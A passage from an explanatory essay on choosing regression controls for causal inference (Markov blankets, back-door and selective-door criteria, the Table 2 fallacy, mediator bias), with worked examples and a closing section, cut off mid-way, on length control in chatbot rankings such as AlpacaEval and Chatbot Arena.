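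An analyst who ran only the full regression would conclude that X does not matter, although it has a large effect on the outcome and a correlation of 0.92 with it. H, which affects nothing, would look as important as K. In a simpler simulation, where eight independent predictors affected the outcome equally, all the coefficients were about equal, as they should be. Vowels concludes that linear regression results depend predictably on the graph but cannot identify the important variables for someone who does not know the graph.

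For exploratory work, Vowels recommends measuring each predictor's association with the outcome separately, as well as using methods for discovering the graph. The separate measurements would have detected X, but H would have ranked first, with a correlation that rounds to 1.00, so they measure only association.

### Why better prediction does not make a coefficient causal

In the tutoring table, the regression that predicts best gives the tutoring coefficient the wrong sign, and the regression whose tutoring coefficient equals the total effect has the second-lowest R². This can happen because the residual variance of the full regression is 1 divided by the formula's denominator, and every measured effect of the outcome adds a positive term to that denominator. Adding an effect of the outcome therefore always improves the prediction, whatever it does to the coefficients of the outcome's causes.

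*Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) shows the same thing for medical researchers, with a collider that biases the coefficients while improving the fit. According to the paper, a collider may belong in a model built for prediction, but including one is inadvisable when estimating a causal effect.

Penalising large models does not solve the problem. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a measure of misfit plus 2 points for each coefficient, and analysts choose the model with the lowest total. With 100 students, the regression that includes the award would have an AIC about 135 points lower than the one with only tutoring and motivation. The review *Ecology needs a causal overhaul* has a section headed "Never Use Model Selection (such as AIC) for Causal Inference".

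Averaging over many regressions does not help either if the weights depend on fit. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recounts Young's objection that such weighting is itself a form of model selection. In an example offered in support of the method, one model received 94% of the weight. Averaging the four tutoring regressions with weights based on AIC would give almost all the weight to the last one and produce an estimated effect of about −0.5.

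Some ecologists think this criticism of predictive models goes too far. *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference* (2025) argues that comparing predictions with observations is a key step in testing scientific hypotheses, and distinguishes modelling guided by causal hypotheses from modelling that is not. This is a fair point about testing a graph. Our graph implies that tutoring has a coefficient of zero once motivation and practice are included, so a clearly nonzero coefficient would be evidence against the graph. But the test can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same distribution, such as ours and the one that reverses the arrow between tutoring and motivation.

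A related defence, in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022), applies only to models that are consistent with the causal graph, so an analyst must rule out controls such as the award before comparing predictions. Even with the right controls, ordinary prediction error may not be the best criterion for choosing a model. *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (2023) compared criteria for choosing among flexible models of an outcome. The R-risk led to the most valid effect estimates. It measures error after subtracting from both the outcome and the treatment what the controls predict. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem uses the same subtraction to isolate a coefficient.

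### When the blanket and the nonzero coefficients differ

A variable in the blanket can have a coefficient of zero if the parts of its numerator cancel. Suppose that tutoring also teaches exam technique, which raises the score directly by 1 per unit of tutoring. The cause part is then 1 and the collider part is −1, so tutoring has a coefficient of 0 in the full regression although its total effect is 2. Loh and Bühlmann exclude such cases by assumption, noting that exact cancellation has probability zero if the effects are independent draws from continuous distributions. Near-cancellation is a more practical concern. With a direct effect of 0.9 instead of 1, the coefficient is −0.05, which one could not distinguish from zero in a small sample.

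Unmeasured variables cause the opposite problem. If nobody recorded motivation, a regression on tutoring and practice gives tutoring a coefficient of 0.5, although it has no direct effect on the score, because tutoring partly stands in for motivation. *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) defines the blanket in a way that also covers graphs with hidden variables. The blanket contains every variable joined directly to the outcome, and every variable connected to it by a path on which all the intermediate variables are colliders. Two variables with a hidden common cause count as directly joined.

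Such a path can give a variable a coefficient whose sign is the opposite of its effect. Suppose the school gives out tutoring vouchers at random, and each unit of voucher, W, adds one unit of tutoring, so that X = Z + W + e₂. Giving a student one unit of voucher raises their score by 1 on average. But if we regress the score on vouchers, tutoring and practice, with motivation still unrecorded, the coefficient of vouchers is −0.5. Among students with the same amount of tutoring, those without vouchers tend to be more motivated, because they sought out the tutoring themselves.

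A variable can be a cause of the outcome and still have a coefficient of zero if its effect is nonlinear. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one lands heads and 0 otherwise. The coins together determine the outcome, but each coin alone is independent of it, and a linear regression gives both a coefficient of zero. Pellet and Elisseeff use this pattern, known as XOR, as an example of a distribution that is not faithful.

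A linear model can also give weight to variables outside the Markov blanket. For example, practice might grow with the square root of tutoring, and the score with the square of practice. If little else affects practice, the score is then roughly proportional to tutoring, so a linear regression of the score on practice and tutoring will put most of the weight on tutoring, even though only practice affects the score directly.

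Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*, identify conditions that prevent this second error. They prove that under these conditions, every variable with a nonzero coefficient in a modified form of ridge regression belongs to the Markov boundary, even if the true relationship is nonlinear. The main condition is that the predictors' averages depend linearly on the combinations of predictors that matter for the outcome, as they do when the predictors are jointly normal. The method may find only part of the boundary. Minimising squared error fits only the outcome's average, so a variable that changes the outcome's spread but not its average can belong to the boundary and still have a coefficient of zero.

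### Variable selection and significance tests

In real samples, an estimated coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so analysts use the lasso or significance tests to decide which coefficients to treat as zero. They often interpret the remaining variables as the causes of the outcome.

*Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) treats methods that select a small set of predictors as approximate searches for the Markov blanket, so even a perfect search would return effects and spouses along with causes. The lasso may also miss part of the blanket. If the predictors are on a common scale, a strong enough penalty leaves only the one most correlated with the outcome, which is the award in the tutoring example.

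Even with enough data and a suitable penalty, the lasso keeps exactly the right variables only if the irrepresentable condition holds. Roughly, the variables that belong in the model must not be too good at predicting the ones that don't. In the regression of the score on tutoring, motivation and practice, tutoring does not belong. If we standardise all three and predict tutoring from the other two, the coefficients sum to 0.97. The condition requires a sum below 1, so this example only just satisfies it. *Instrument variable detection with graph learning* (2020) warns that variables in a causal graph may be heavily correlated, and advises checking the correlations between selected and discarded variables.

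In practice the lasso also misses causes. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) used it to estimate the Markov blanket in 1,000 simulated systems of 12 variables. In small samples, the lasso often left out at least one direct cause of the outcome, and it still did so in some systems at the largest sample size.

Aliferis and colleagues tested several selection methods on up to nine simulated networks and measured how far the selected variables were from the outcome in the true graph. A score of 0 means that every selected variable was a direct cause or effect, and 1 means that the variables were as far away as randomly chosen ones. Two versions of the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, averaged 0.71 and 0.78 with 200 cases and did no better with 5,000 (0.73 and 0.78). A method designed to find direct causes and effects by testing for conditional independence improved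 from 0.19 with 200 cases to 0.04 with 5,000.

Several of the methods that selected distant variables still predicted the outcome about as well as the causal methods did. Distant variables often repeat information that nearby ones contain, and modern classifiers tolerate redundant inputs. Aliferis and colleagues therefore call good prediction "greatly misleading" as a guide to the quality of causal hypotheses. They add that whole research programmes rest on experiments suggested by this kind of variable selection. Their comparison did not test whether any method could tell causes from effects, so a method with a perfect score would still list the award and practice together without distinguishing cause from effect.

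Significance tests have the same limitation. In the full tutoring regression with 100 students, the t-statistics would be about 10 for the award, 5.8 for practice, 4.5 for motivation and −4.5 for tutoring. All four are highly significant. If we read them causally, we would conclude that the award matters most and that tutoring lowers scores.

If every predictor precedes the outcome and no common causes are missing, the outcome's Markov blanket contains only its direct causes. In a linear system with a large sample, only those causes will then have significant coefficients, apart from false positives. For the exam score, the significant predictors would be practice and motivation but not tutoring, even though paying for tutoring would raise scores.

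## Choosing controls for each effect

To estimate the effect of paying for tutoring, we need a regression whose controls form an adjustment set, meaning that they make the coefficient of tutoring equal the effect we want. We can use a causal graph to look for an adjustment set for a total effect in four steps.

1. List the back-door paths, which are the paths between the cause and the outcome that begin with an arrow into the cause.
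2. Rule out every direct or indirect effect of the cause as a control.
3. Among the remaining variables, find a set that blocks all the back-door paths.
4. Check that the set does not open another back-door path by including a collider or an effect of one. If it does, block that path as well or try a different set.

In 1993, Judea Pearl published the back-door criterion for choosing controls. A set of controls satisfies it if no control is an effect of the cause and the controls block every path between the cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause.

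These conditions are enough because the other paths, which begin with an arrow out of the cause, either carry the total effect or are blocked. The paths that carry it follow the arrows all the way to the outcome. On the rest, the arrows reverse direction somewhere, and the first reversal is a collider. This collider is an effect of the cause, so neither it nor any of its effects is among the controls, and the path stays blocked.

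In a linear model, the coefficient of the cause then equals its total effect. In general, we have to predict the outcome at X = x for each combination of control values and average the predictions over the population:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[ E[Y | X = x, controls] ]

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) note in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that a single coefficient may not fully summarise this effect if the relationship is nonlinear.

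### Four searches in the tutoring example

| Cause | Back-door paths to the score | Possible controls | Adjustment sets | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation Z | None | None | No controls needed | 2 |
| Tutoring X | X ← Z → Y | Z | Z | 1 |
| Practice M | M ← X ← Z → Y; M ← X → C ← Y | X, Z | X, or Z, or both | 1 |
| Award C | C ← Y; C ← X → M → Y; C ← X ← Z → Y | X, Z, M | None exists | |

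Nothing in the graph affects motivation, so we estimate its effect by regressing the score on motivation alone. To estimate the effect of tutoring, we control for motivation. For practice, a collider already blocks the path through the award, as long as we leave the award out of the regression. We block the other path by controlling for either tutoring or motivation.

No set of controls makes the award's coefficient equal its effect, because the score affects the award directly, with no variable between them to control for. If we control for tutoring, with or without the other variables, the coefficient is v/(v + 1), where v is the variance of the score that the controls leave unexplained. This gives 0.71 with tutoring alone, 0.67 with motivation added and 0.5 with practice added as well. The coefficient stays above zero as long as any of that variance remains. The graph already shows that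 the award has no effect on the score, so we don't need a regression to estimate that effect.

According to Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016), in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, if we could measure every variable in the graph, a single variable of interest would lack a back-door set only when the outcome is one of its direct causes. Otherwise, the variable's direct causes form such a set. This is useful in practice because, as Hünermund and Louw (2020) point out in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, researchers often know in detail how people came to receive a treatment, for example because administrative rules decided it, whereas the causes of an outcome may be too many to list.

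### The complete adjustment criterion

Every set of controls that satisfies the back-door criterion is valid, but so are some sets that violate it. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives the example of a drug and long-term alcohol abuse. If the drinking came before the drug, it affects both drug use and the outcome, so we should control for it. If it came afterwards, the drug affects the drinking in the paper's graph, but the drinking has had no time to affect the outcome. Controlling for it is then unnecessary but harmless, although the back-door criterion forbids it. An analyst who does not know which came first can therefore control for drinking.

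Their adjustment criterion covers both cases. It also has two conditions:

- No control lies on a directed path from the cause to the outcome, or is an effect of a variable on such a path other than the cause itself. The outcome counts as part of the path.
- The controls block every path that is not a directed path from the cause to the outcome.

The criterion is complete, meaning that if a set fails either condition, adjusting for it gives the wrong answer in some model with the same graph. Shpitser and colleagues prove that if a set works, removing all the effects of the cause from it leaves a set that satisfies the simpler back-door criterion. For a single cause, the four steps therefore find an adjustment set whenever one exists.

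Perković and colleagues extend the criterion to graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. They also give a set of controls that works if any set does, which contains all the direct and indirect causes of the treatment or the outcome except those that the first condition rules out. In the tutoring example, these causes are motivation and practice. Practice lies on the directed path from tutoring to the score, so the first condition rules it out and the set contains only motivation.

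Listing paths by hand becomes impractical as the graph grows. In a graph with ten variables besides the cause and outcome, and an arrow between every pair, almost 10 million paths connect the cause and outcome. Programs such as DAGitty avoid listing paths. They delete the arrows that begin directed paths from the cause to the outcome, then check whether the controls d-separate the two variables in the remaining graph.

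### Controls that look harmless

Cinelli and colleagues sort possible controls using 18 small graphs. In six of them, the control removes bias, and in four of those six it is not a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. For example, an unrecorded factor may affect the outcome directly but affect the treatment only through the control, Z. Controlling for Z then blocks the back-door path, even though Z affects the outcome only through the treatment. In seven graphs, the control adds bias, and most of these involve mediators, colliders or their effects. In the remaining five, the control does not change the bias but can change the precision of the estimate.

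| Position of the control | Bias | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the outcome, directly or through a mediator | None | Usually better |
| Affects only the treatment | None if there is no unmeasured confounding; otherwise amplifies it | Worse |
| Is affected by the treatment and has no other link to the outcome | None | Worse |

These differences in precision follow from the standard error of a coefficient, which is approximately

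√[residual variance / (n × variance of D̃)],

where n is the sample size and D̃ is again the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. A control that predicts the outcome reduces the numerator. A control that predicts the treatment reduces the denominator.

In the tutoring example with 100 students, controlling for motivation gives a standard error of 0.14 for the effect of tutoring. Suppose that half of the remaining variance in exam scores comes from how well each student slept the night before. Controlling for sleep as well lowers the standard error to 0.10, the same reduction as doubling the number of students. Now suppose instead that half of the variation in tutoring unrelated to motivation comes from vouchers that the school distributes at random. Controlling for motivation and vouchers, but not sleep, raises the standard error to 0.20, the same increase as halving the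 number of students. The coefficient on tutoring is 1 on average in all three regressions.

The same formula helps us choose between adjustment sets. With 100 students, the standard error for practice is 0.12 if we control for tutoring, 0.07 if we control for motivation, and 0.10 if we control for both. Adding tutoring to motivation raises the error because tutoring predicts practice but doesn't help predict the score once we know practice and motivation. Cinelli and colleagues recommend controlling for variables close to the outcome rather than variables close to the treatment, as long as the set still removes the bias.

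### Bias amplification

A control that affects only the treatment does more damage when there is unmeasured confounding. Suppose that a course X has no effect on the exam score Y. Random vouchers W lead students to take more of the course, and ambition U, which nobody recorded, leads them both to take more of it and to score higher:

X = W + U + e₁

Y = U + e₂

All four variables on the right are independent with variance 1. If we regress the score on the course alone, their covariance is 1 and the variance of X is 3, so the coefficient is 1/3 instead of 0. If we control for the vouchers, we use only the part of X that they do not predict, which is U + e₁. Its variance is 2 and its covariance with the score is still 1, so the coefficient rises to 1/2.

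The vouchers had nothing to do with ambition, so the variation they caused in who took the course was the most trustworthy. Controlling for them removes that variation, and ambition then accounts for a larger share of what remains. In a linear model of this form, adding the control divides the existing bias by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the treatment's variance that the control explains. Here vouchers explain a third of the variance, so the bias grows by half. If they explained 90%, the bias would be ten times as large as without the control.

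The usual statistics do not show that the vouchers are a bad control. Adding them raises R² from 0.17 to 0.25. With 100 students, their coefficient of −1/2 would have a t-statistic of about −3.3, so an analyst who kept the significant predictors would keep them. The vouchers are useful as an instrumental variable instead. The estimated effect is then their covariance with the score divided by their covariance with the course, which is 0/1 = 0, the correct answer.

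Cinelli and colleagues use this case to caution against the common advice to control for every pre-treatment variable that predicts who receives the treatment. This advice comes from work on propensity scores, which are estimated probabilities of treatment. Its defenders can fairly reply that analysts rarely know that a variable affects only the treatment, and that leaving out a real confounder may be worse than including such a variable.

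Suppose the vouchers also raise the score directly by c per unit. The coefficient of the course is then (1 + c)/3 without the vouchers as a control, and still 1/2 with them. If c is above 0.5, controlling for the vouchers reduces the bias. If c is 0.2, the vouchers are still a confounder, but controlling for them increases the bias from 0.4 to 0.5. When an important confounder is missing, we usually cannot tell from the graph alone whether another control will help, and we need some idea of how strong the effects are.

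### Why one regression seldom gives every total effect

Estimating the effect of tutoring requires controlling for motivation, but estimating the total effect of motivation requires leaving tutoring out, so no single regression can do both. The same conflict arises whenever one predictor affects the outcome both through a second predictor and by another route. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) states more generally that a model built to estimate the effect of one exposure does not provide the total effects of its other variables, except under "extremely restrictive circumstances".

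Ignoring this conflict leads to what Westreich and Greenland call the Table 2 fallacy, the assumption that all the coefficients in a table measure the same kind of effect. They cite a study of violence at work and psychotropic drug use that listed hazard ratios for violence, gender, age, education and income in one table. The article did not explain that their meanings might differ.

Their stroke example uses logistic regression and assumes that strokes are uncommon, but we can work through a linear version with the same structure. Each variable affects all the later ones in the order age, smoking, HIV infection, stroke risk. We give every arrow a coefficient of 1 and every noise term a variance of 1. We can then add an unmeasured factor U, also with variance 1, where each unit of U raises both smoking and stroke risk by one unit.

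| Variable | Total effect on stroke risk | Coefficient with all three predictors, no U | Coefficient with all three predictors, U unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV infection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without U, the three coefficients are equal, although age has four times the total effect of HIV infection. The coefficients leave out indirect effects, which make up half of smoking's total effect and three quarters of age's.

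With U in the graph, only the HIV coefficient is still correct, because controlling for smoking also blocks the path HIV ← smoking ← U → stroke. Among people of the same age, each extra unit of smoking goes with an extra half unit of U on average, which raises the smoking coefficient to 1.5. Among people who smoke the same amount, each extra unit of age goes with half a unit less of U on average, because age accounts for more of their smoking. This lowers the age coefficient to 0.5, so someone who ranked the variables by the coefficients in the table would put age last.

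Separate regressions solve part of the problem. Age has no back-door paths, so regressing stroke risk on age alone gives the correct total effect of 4, even with U unmeasured. For smoking, we would need to control for both age and U. Controlling for age alone gives a coefficient of 2.5 instead of 2.

Westreich and Greenland also consider a regression that lets the effect of HIV infection differ between smokers and non-smokers. The difference may be real and correctly estimated, but it could exist because the missing factor, U, is more common among smokers and makes HIV infection more dangerous. In that case, persuading people to stop smoking would not reduce the harm that HIV does to them.

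### The fallacy in three million births

In *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) measured how much difference separate models make in real data. They analysed 2,963,888 single births in California between 2007 and 2012, 7.2% of them preterm. Their main question was how preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy involving high blood pressure, affects the risk of preterm birth.

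In their graph, a previous preterm birth and alcohol abuse each affect both preeclampsia and preterm birth. Drug abuse affects alcohol abuse and preterm birth, and education affects only preterm birth. The mother's age, race, smoking and body mass index affect all the other variables, so every model included them. The joint model contained preeclampsia, previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and education. The researchers then fitted separate models for previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and education, and added drug abuse as a control in the alcohol abuse model. The table gives risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

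| Variable | Joint model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 (4.59 to 4.70) | |
| Previous preterm birth | 3.56 (3.47 to 3.66) | 3.91 (3.81 to 4.00) |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 (1.42 to 1.56) | 1.15 (1.10 to 1.22) |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 (1.11 to 1.14) | 1.13 (1.12 to 1.14) |

The ratio for previous preterm birth rose by 10% because the separate model includes the risk that passes through preeclampsia. The ratio for education barely changed, as expected, because education does not affect preeclampsia in the graph. The ratio for alcohol abuse changed most. It rose to 1.61 when the researchers removed preeclampsia from the model without adding drug abuse, and controlling for drug abuse brought it down to 1.15.

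Bandoli and colleagues describe this as a 23% reduction in the ratio, which understates the change, because the estimated increase in risk from alcohol abuse fell from 49% to 15%. In the joint model, alcohol abuse appears to raise the risk about four times as much as having little education does, but in the separate models the two increases are nearly equal and their confidence intervals overlap.

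The researchers stress that these estimates depend on the graph. If alcohol abuse leads some women to abuse drugs, controlling for drug abuse removes part of the effect of alcohol. In the graph, drug abuse affects preeclampsia only through alcohol abuse, which the researchers consider a strong and perhaps unlikely assumption. If it is false, the estimate for preeclampsia is confounded too. The records also lacked the date of diagnosis, and some women developed preeclampsia after 37 weeks, when a preterm birth was no longer possible. Still, the comparison shows that a control can be good enough for estimating one effect even when its own coefficient is far off.

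### When all the coefficients are causal

Shimokawa gives a condition under which every coefficient in a linear regression is causal. For each predictor, the other predictors must block all of its back-door paths to the outcome. To check this, we only need to confirm that each back-door path without a collider passes through at least one other predictor.

Each coefficient is then a controlled total effect, which is the effect of changing one predictor while interventions hold the others fixed. It therefore includes every directed path that avoids the other predictors. Together, the coefficients predict what would happen if we set all the predictors at once. The condition is sufficient for this interpretation and, except for coincidental values of the path coefficients, also necessary.

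The regression of the exam score on tutoring and motivation satisfies the condition, and both coefficients are 1. Adding practice still satisfies the condition, but the coefficient of tutoring becomes 0. Both coefficients of tutoring are correct, because the first is its effect with motivation held fixed and the second is its effect with motivation and practice held fixed. A ranking of coefficients can therefore change with the choice of predictors even when every coefficient is causal. Adding the award as well violates the condition, because no predictor lies between the award and the score, and all four coefficients are then wrong.

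In the stroke example, U violates the condition only for smoking, but the age coefficient is also wrong. Shimokawa derives how an error in one coefficient leads to errors in others. The smoking coefficient is 0.5 too high. Each unit of age raises smoking by one unit, so the age coefficient is too low by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. HIV infection has no effect on smoking, so its coefficient has no error.

Controlled total effects are the same as total effects if no predictor affects another. An experiment that randomises several factors independently meets this condition and removes the factors' back-door paths, so its coefficients can be compared as total effects. In observational data about people's health, education or work, predictors that do not affect one another are rare.

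### What to report about the controls

Many researchers nevertheless interpret the coefficients of their controls. Hünermund and Louw examined 724 papers with regression models, published in two management journals between 2015 and 2020, and found that 340 (47%) did so. Reviewers had also asked Hünermund and Louw to do this in their own papers, arguing that the coefficients could help researchers working on related questions. Another common argument is that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can use published coefficients.

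Hünermund and Louw reply that a control can fully remove confounding without having a meaningful coefficient. They simulated 1,000 cases in which a hidden variable affects two others, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ affects the treatment, Z₂ affects the outcome, and the treatment raises the outcome by 1. Controlling for Z₁ alone gave an estimate of 0.97 for the treatment, close to the true value, and a coefficient of 0.54 for Z₁. When they added Z₂, the coefficient of Z₁ fell to −0.02. Hünermund and Louw call zero the true effect of Z₁, but this is only its direct effect. Its total effect is 1, because each unit of Z₁ raises the treatment by one unit, which raises the outcome by 1. The coefficient of 0.54 matches neither effect, so a meta-analysis that treated it as an effect would be combining a meaningless number with others.

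They conclude that authors should leave such coefficients out of the main results or move them to an appendix, unless the regression includes all the relevant causes of the outcome. Shimokawa's condition is less demanding, since under it we can omit a cause, such as sleep, that is unconnected to the predictors. Authors also need not worry when a control's coefficient has an unexpected sign, because a valid control need not be a cause of the outcome.

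Westreich and Greenland describe several ways of reporting results. A study of one exposure can limit its table to that exposure and list the controls in a footnote, which leaves room to show how the estimate changes under different causal graphs. A study of several variables can use a separate model for each, with its own controls. Researchers who want direct effects can report them from one model, but they should label them as direct and must also control for any confounders of those effects.

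Separate models require more work, because each variable needs as much thought about confounding as the main exposure. They also discard information that other researchers may need. Suppose a second team studies the same population and records HIV infection and age but not smoking. In the linear stroke example with U, their HIV coefficient would be 2 instead of 1. To correct it, they need the smoking coefficient from the first study, which is 1.5, and an estimate of how much more people with HIV smoke than others of the same age, which is 2/3 of a unit per unit of HIV infection. Subtracting 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 from their coefficient gives the correct value of 1.

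Westreich and Greenland say that such corrections need the direct effect of smoking. When U is present, however, the direct effect of 1 would remove only two thirds of the bias. The confounded coefficient of 1.5 removes all of it, because smoking is also a proxy for U in the second study. The reviewers therefore had a good reason to ask for these coefficients, though not to interpret them as effects. Reporting them in an appendix, labelled as adjustment terms, keeps them available for this kind of correction.

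## Controlling for a mediator

Adding practice to the regression of exam scores on tutoring and motivation lowers the coefficient of tutoring from 1 to 0, because tutoring works only by making students practise more. The coefficient of any cause can fall to zero in this way if the regression includes all the mediators through which it works. A variable with a coefficient of zero could therefore have no effect or be one of the strongest causes in the data.

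The size of the drop follows from an identity that holds for all least-squares regressions:

coefficient of X without M = coefficient of X with M + (coefficient of M) × (slope of M on X)

All three regressions must include the same other controls. For tutoring and practice, with motivation as the other control, this gives 1 = 0 + 1 × 1. The identity holds whatever the causal relations between the variables, but researchers often read the last term as the part of the effect that passes through M, and report it as the percentage that M "explains". When we add motivation to a regression on tutoring alone, the coefficient of tutoring falls from 1.5 to 1, and the identity gives 1.5 = 1 + 1 × 0.5. Here the last term is confounding, because motivation affects tutoring and not the other way round. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we need the graph to tell mediation from confounding.

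### When the remaining coefficient is a direct effect

Some analysts control for a mediator on purpose, because they want to know the direct effect. The single-door criterion gives two conditions under which the coefficient of X in a linear model equals its direct effect on Y:

- No control is an effect of the outcome.
- The controls block every path between X and Y except the arrow from X to Y.

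Shimokawa credits this result to two 1998 papers, one by Spirtes and colleagues and one by Pearl. In the tutoring example, practice and motivation together meet both conditions, so the coefficient of 0 is correct. Practice alone does not meet them, because it leaves the path through motivation open.

The second condition is stricter than the back-door criterion. To estimate a total effect, we have to account for the common causes of X and Y. To estimate a direct effect, we also have to account for the common causes of the mediator and Y, which remain even if X is randomised.

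### When the mediator and the outcome share a cause

Suppose that we assign X at random, and that an unrecorded variable U affects both M and the outcome:

M = X + U + e₁

Y = U + e₂

All the variables on the right are independent and have variance 1. Neither X nor M affects Y, and regressing Y on X alone correctly gives X a coefficient of 0. Now we add M to the regression. Subtracting X from M leaves U + e₁, and half of its variance comes from U, so the best prediction of U is 0.5(M − X). This is also the regression's prediction of Y, so X gets a coefficient of −0.5 and M gets +0.5.

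Among cases with the same M, those with a higher X needed less U to reach it, and U raises Y. For example, suppose X is whether a person is a man, M is their job level, and U is their skill. If a firm favours men in promotions, the women at each level will be more skilled on average than the men. If pay depends only on skill, the men at each level will earn half a unit less, and auditors who control for job level will conclude that the firm underpays men. If the firm underpaid women by half a unit, the coefficient on X would be 0 and the auditors would find nothing wrong.

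The same error occurs when M is a real mediator. If each unit of M also raises Y by one unit, the total effect of X is 1, all of it through M, but the regression gives X a coefficient of −0.5 and M a coefficient of 1.5. A researcher who used the identity above would report that M explains 150% of the effect and that X otherwise lowers Y.

Randomising X removes the arrows into X but leaves the arrow from U to M. To estimate the direct effect, we have to measure U and control for it, or randomise M as well.

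### Two less obvious errors

Controlling for a mediator can make the coefficient on X a misleading measure of its importance even without unobserved confounding. In the next two examples, every arrow has a path coefficient of 1, every noise term has variance 1, and X has no back-door paths.

In the first example, X affects M, M affects Y, and M also affects a fourth variable, Z, which affects nothing. Z could be a symptom of M or an imperfect measurement of it:

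M = X + e₁

Z = M + e₂

Y = M + e₃

The total effect of X is 1, but controlling for Z, a consequence of the mediator, halves the coefficient of X. Z − X equals e₁ + e₂, and the best prediction of e₁ from this sum is half of it. The prediction of Y is therefore X + 0.5(Z − X), or 0.5X + 0.5Z.

In the second example, X affects M₁, M₁ affects M₂, and both M₁ and M₂ affect Y:

M₁ = X + e₁

M₂ = M₁ + e₂

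Y = M₁ + M₂ + e₃

The total effect of X is 2, of which 1 passes through M₂ and 1 does not. If we control for M₂, X again gets a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1, even though the only open path is the one we want to measure, X → M₁ → Y. This happens because the best prediction of M₁ from X and M₂ is 0.5X + 0.5M₂, which makes the best prediction of Y 0.5X + 1.5M₂.

| Control | Effect of X that avoids the control | Coefficient of X | Effect of the control | Coefficient of the control |
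|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, a consequence of the mediator | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M₂, the later of two mediators | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In both rows, the control's coefficient is 0.5 too high because the control and the outcome share a cause that the regression leaves out (M in the first row and M₁ in the second). This overestimate lowers X's coefficient.

If we have recorded M₁, we can get the right answer for the second example in two steps. We first regress Y on M₁ and M₂, which gives M₂ a coefficient of 1, its true effect. We then subtract 1 × M₂ from Y and regress the result on X, which gives X a coefficient of 1. No single regression does this, because controlling for M₁ as well as M₂ would reduce the coefficient of X to 0.

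### The selective-door criterion

Shimokawa's selective-door criterion, published in 2025, covers both examples. It also has two conditions:

- The controls block every back-door path from X to the outcome.
- If X affects a control along a directed path that the other controls leave open, then X and the other controls block every back-door path from that control to the outcome.

When both conditions hold, the coefficient of X equals the part of its total effect that does not pass through the controls; otherwise, the two are equal only by coincidence. The back-door criterion, the single-door criterion and the rule that d-separated variables have coefficients of zero are special cases of this result. Both examples above fail the second condition, because the paths Z ← M → Y and M₂ ← M₁ → Y are open.

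The size of the error follows from Shimokawa's rule for how errors spread between coefficients, which also explained the age coefficient in the stroke example. With a single control, and no open back-door path from X, it is

error in the coefficient of X = −(error in the control's coefficient) × (effect of X on the control)

This is −0.5 × 1 in both examples and in the example with the hidden cause U, where the coefficient of M is also 0.5 too high.

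The criterion can also show that controlling for a mediator is useful. If we add an arrow from X to M₂ and a hidden common cause of X and M₁ to the second example, all with path coefficients of 1, the total effect of X becomes 3. Its coefficient without controls is 4, and no set of controls corrects this. If we control for M₁, however, both conditions hold, and the coefficient of X is 1, which is the effect that runs through M₂ but not M₁.

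Shimokawa disagrees with Cinelli and colleagues about why controlling for Z, a consequence of the mediator, causes bias. Cinelli and colleagues describe it as "partially controlling for the mediator", and in a later version of their paper they class it as overcontrol. Shimokawa calls this label somewhat misleading, at least for linear models, and attributes the bias to the same mechanism as collider bias. In that mechanism, an open directed path from X to the control combines with an open back-door path from the control to the outcome.

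The numbers in the first example fit the description of partial control well. If the noise in Z has variance v, the coefficient of X is v/(1 + v). It is 0 if Z is a perfect copy of M, just as if we had controlled for M, and approaches 1 as the noise grows. But if X also raises Z directly by 2 units, the coefficient of X becomes −0.5. Partial control cannot explain this, because even full control for M would only reduce the coefficient to 0. Shimokawa's formula gives the right answer, since X now affects Z by 3 in total and 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Both accounts imply that Z should stay out of a regression meant to estimate a total effect, but Shimokawa's also gives the size and sign of the bias in graphs where the idea of overcontrol fails.

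### Answer length in chatbot rankings

Developers often rank chatbots by having two models answer the same request and asking a person or another language model to judge which answer is better. A regression turns many such choices into a score for each model. Judges tend to choose longer answers, so several rankings control for length. Two of the best-known rankings use similar regressions but describe length differently.

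AlpacaEval is an automated test with 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, and an earlier answer from GPT-4 Turbo to each instruction serves as the baseline. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as an undesirable mediator and seek the direct effect of the model on the judge's preference. Their regression is

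P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function turns a number into a probability. The θ terms represent the models, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect models differently. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length makes less and less difference. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

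Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models to their own requests. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran it, announced "style control" on 28 August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the usual score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. They added the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

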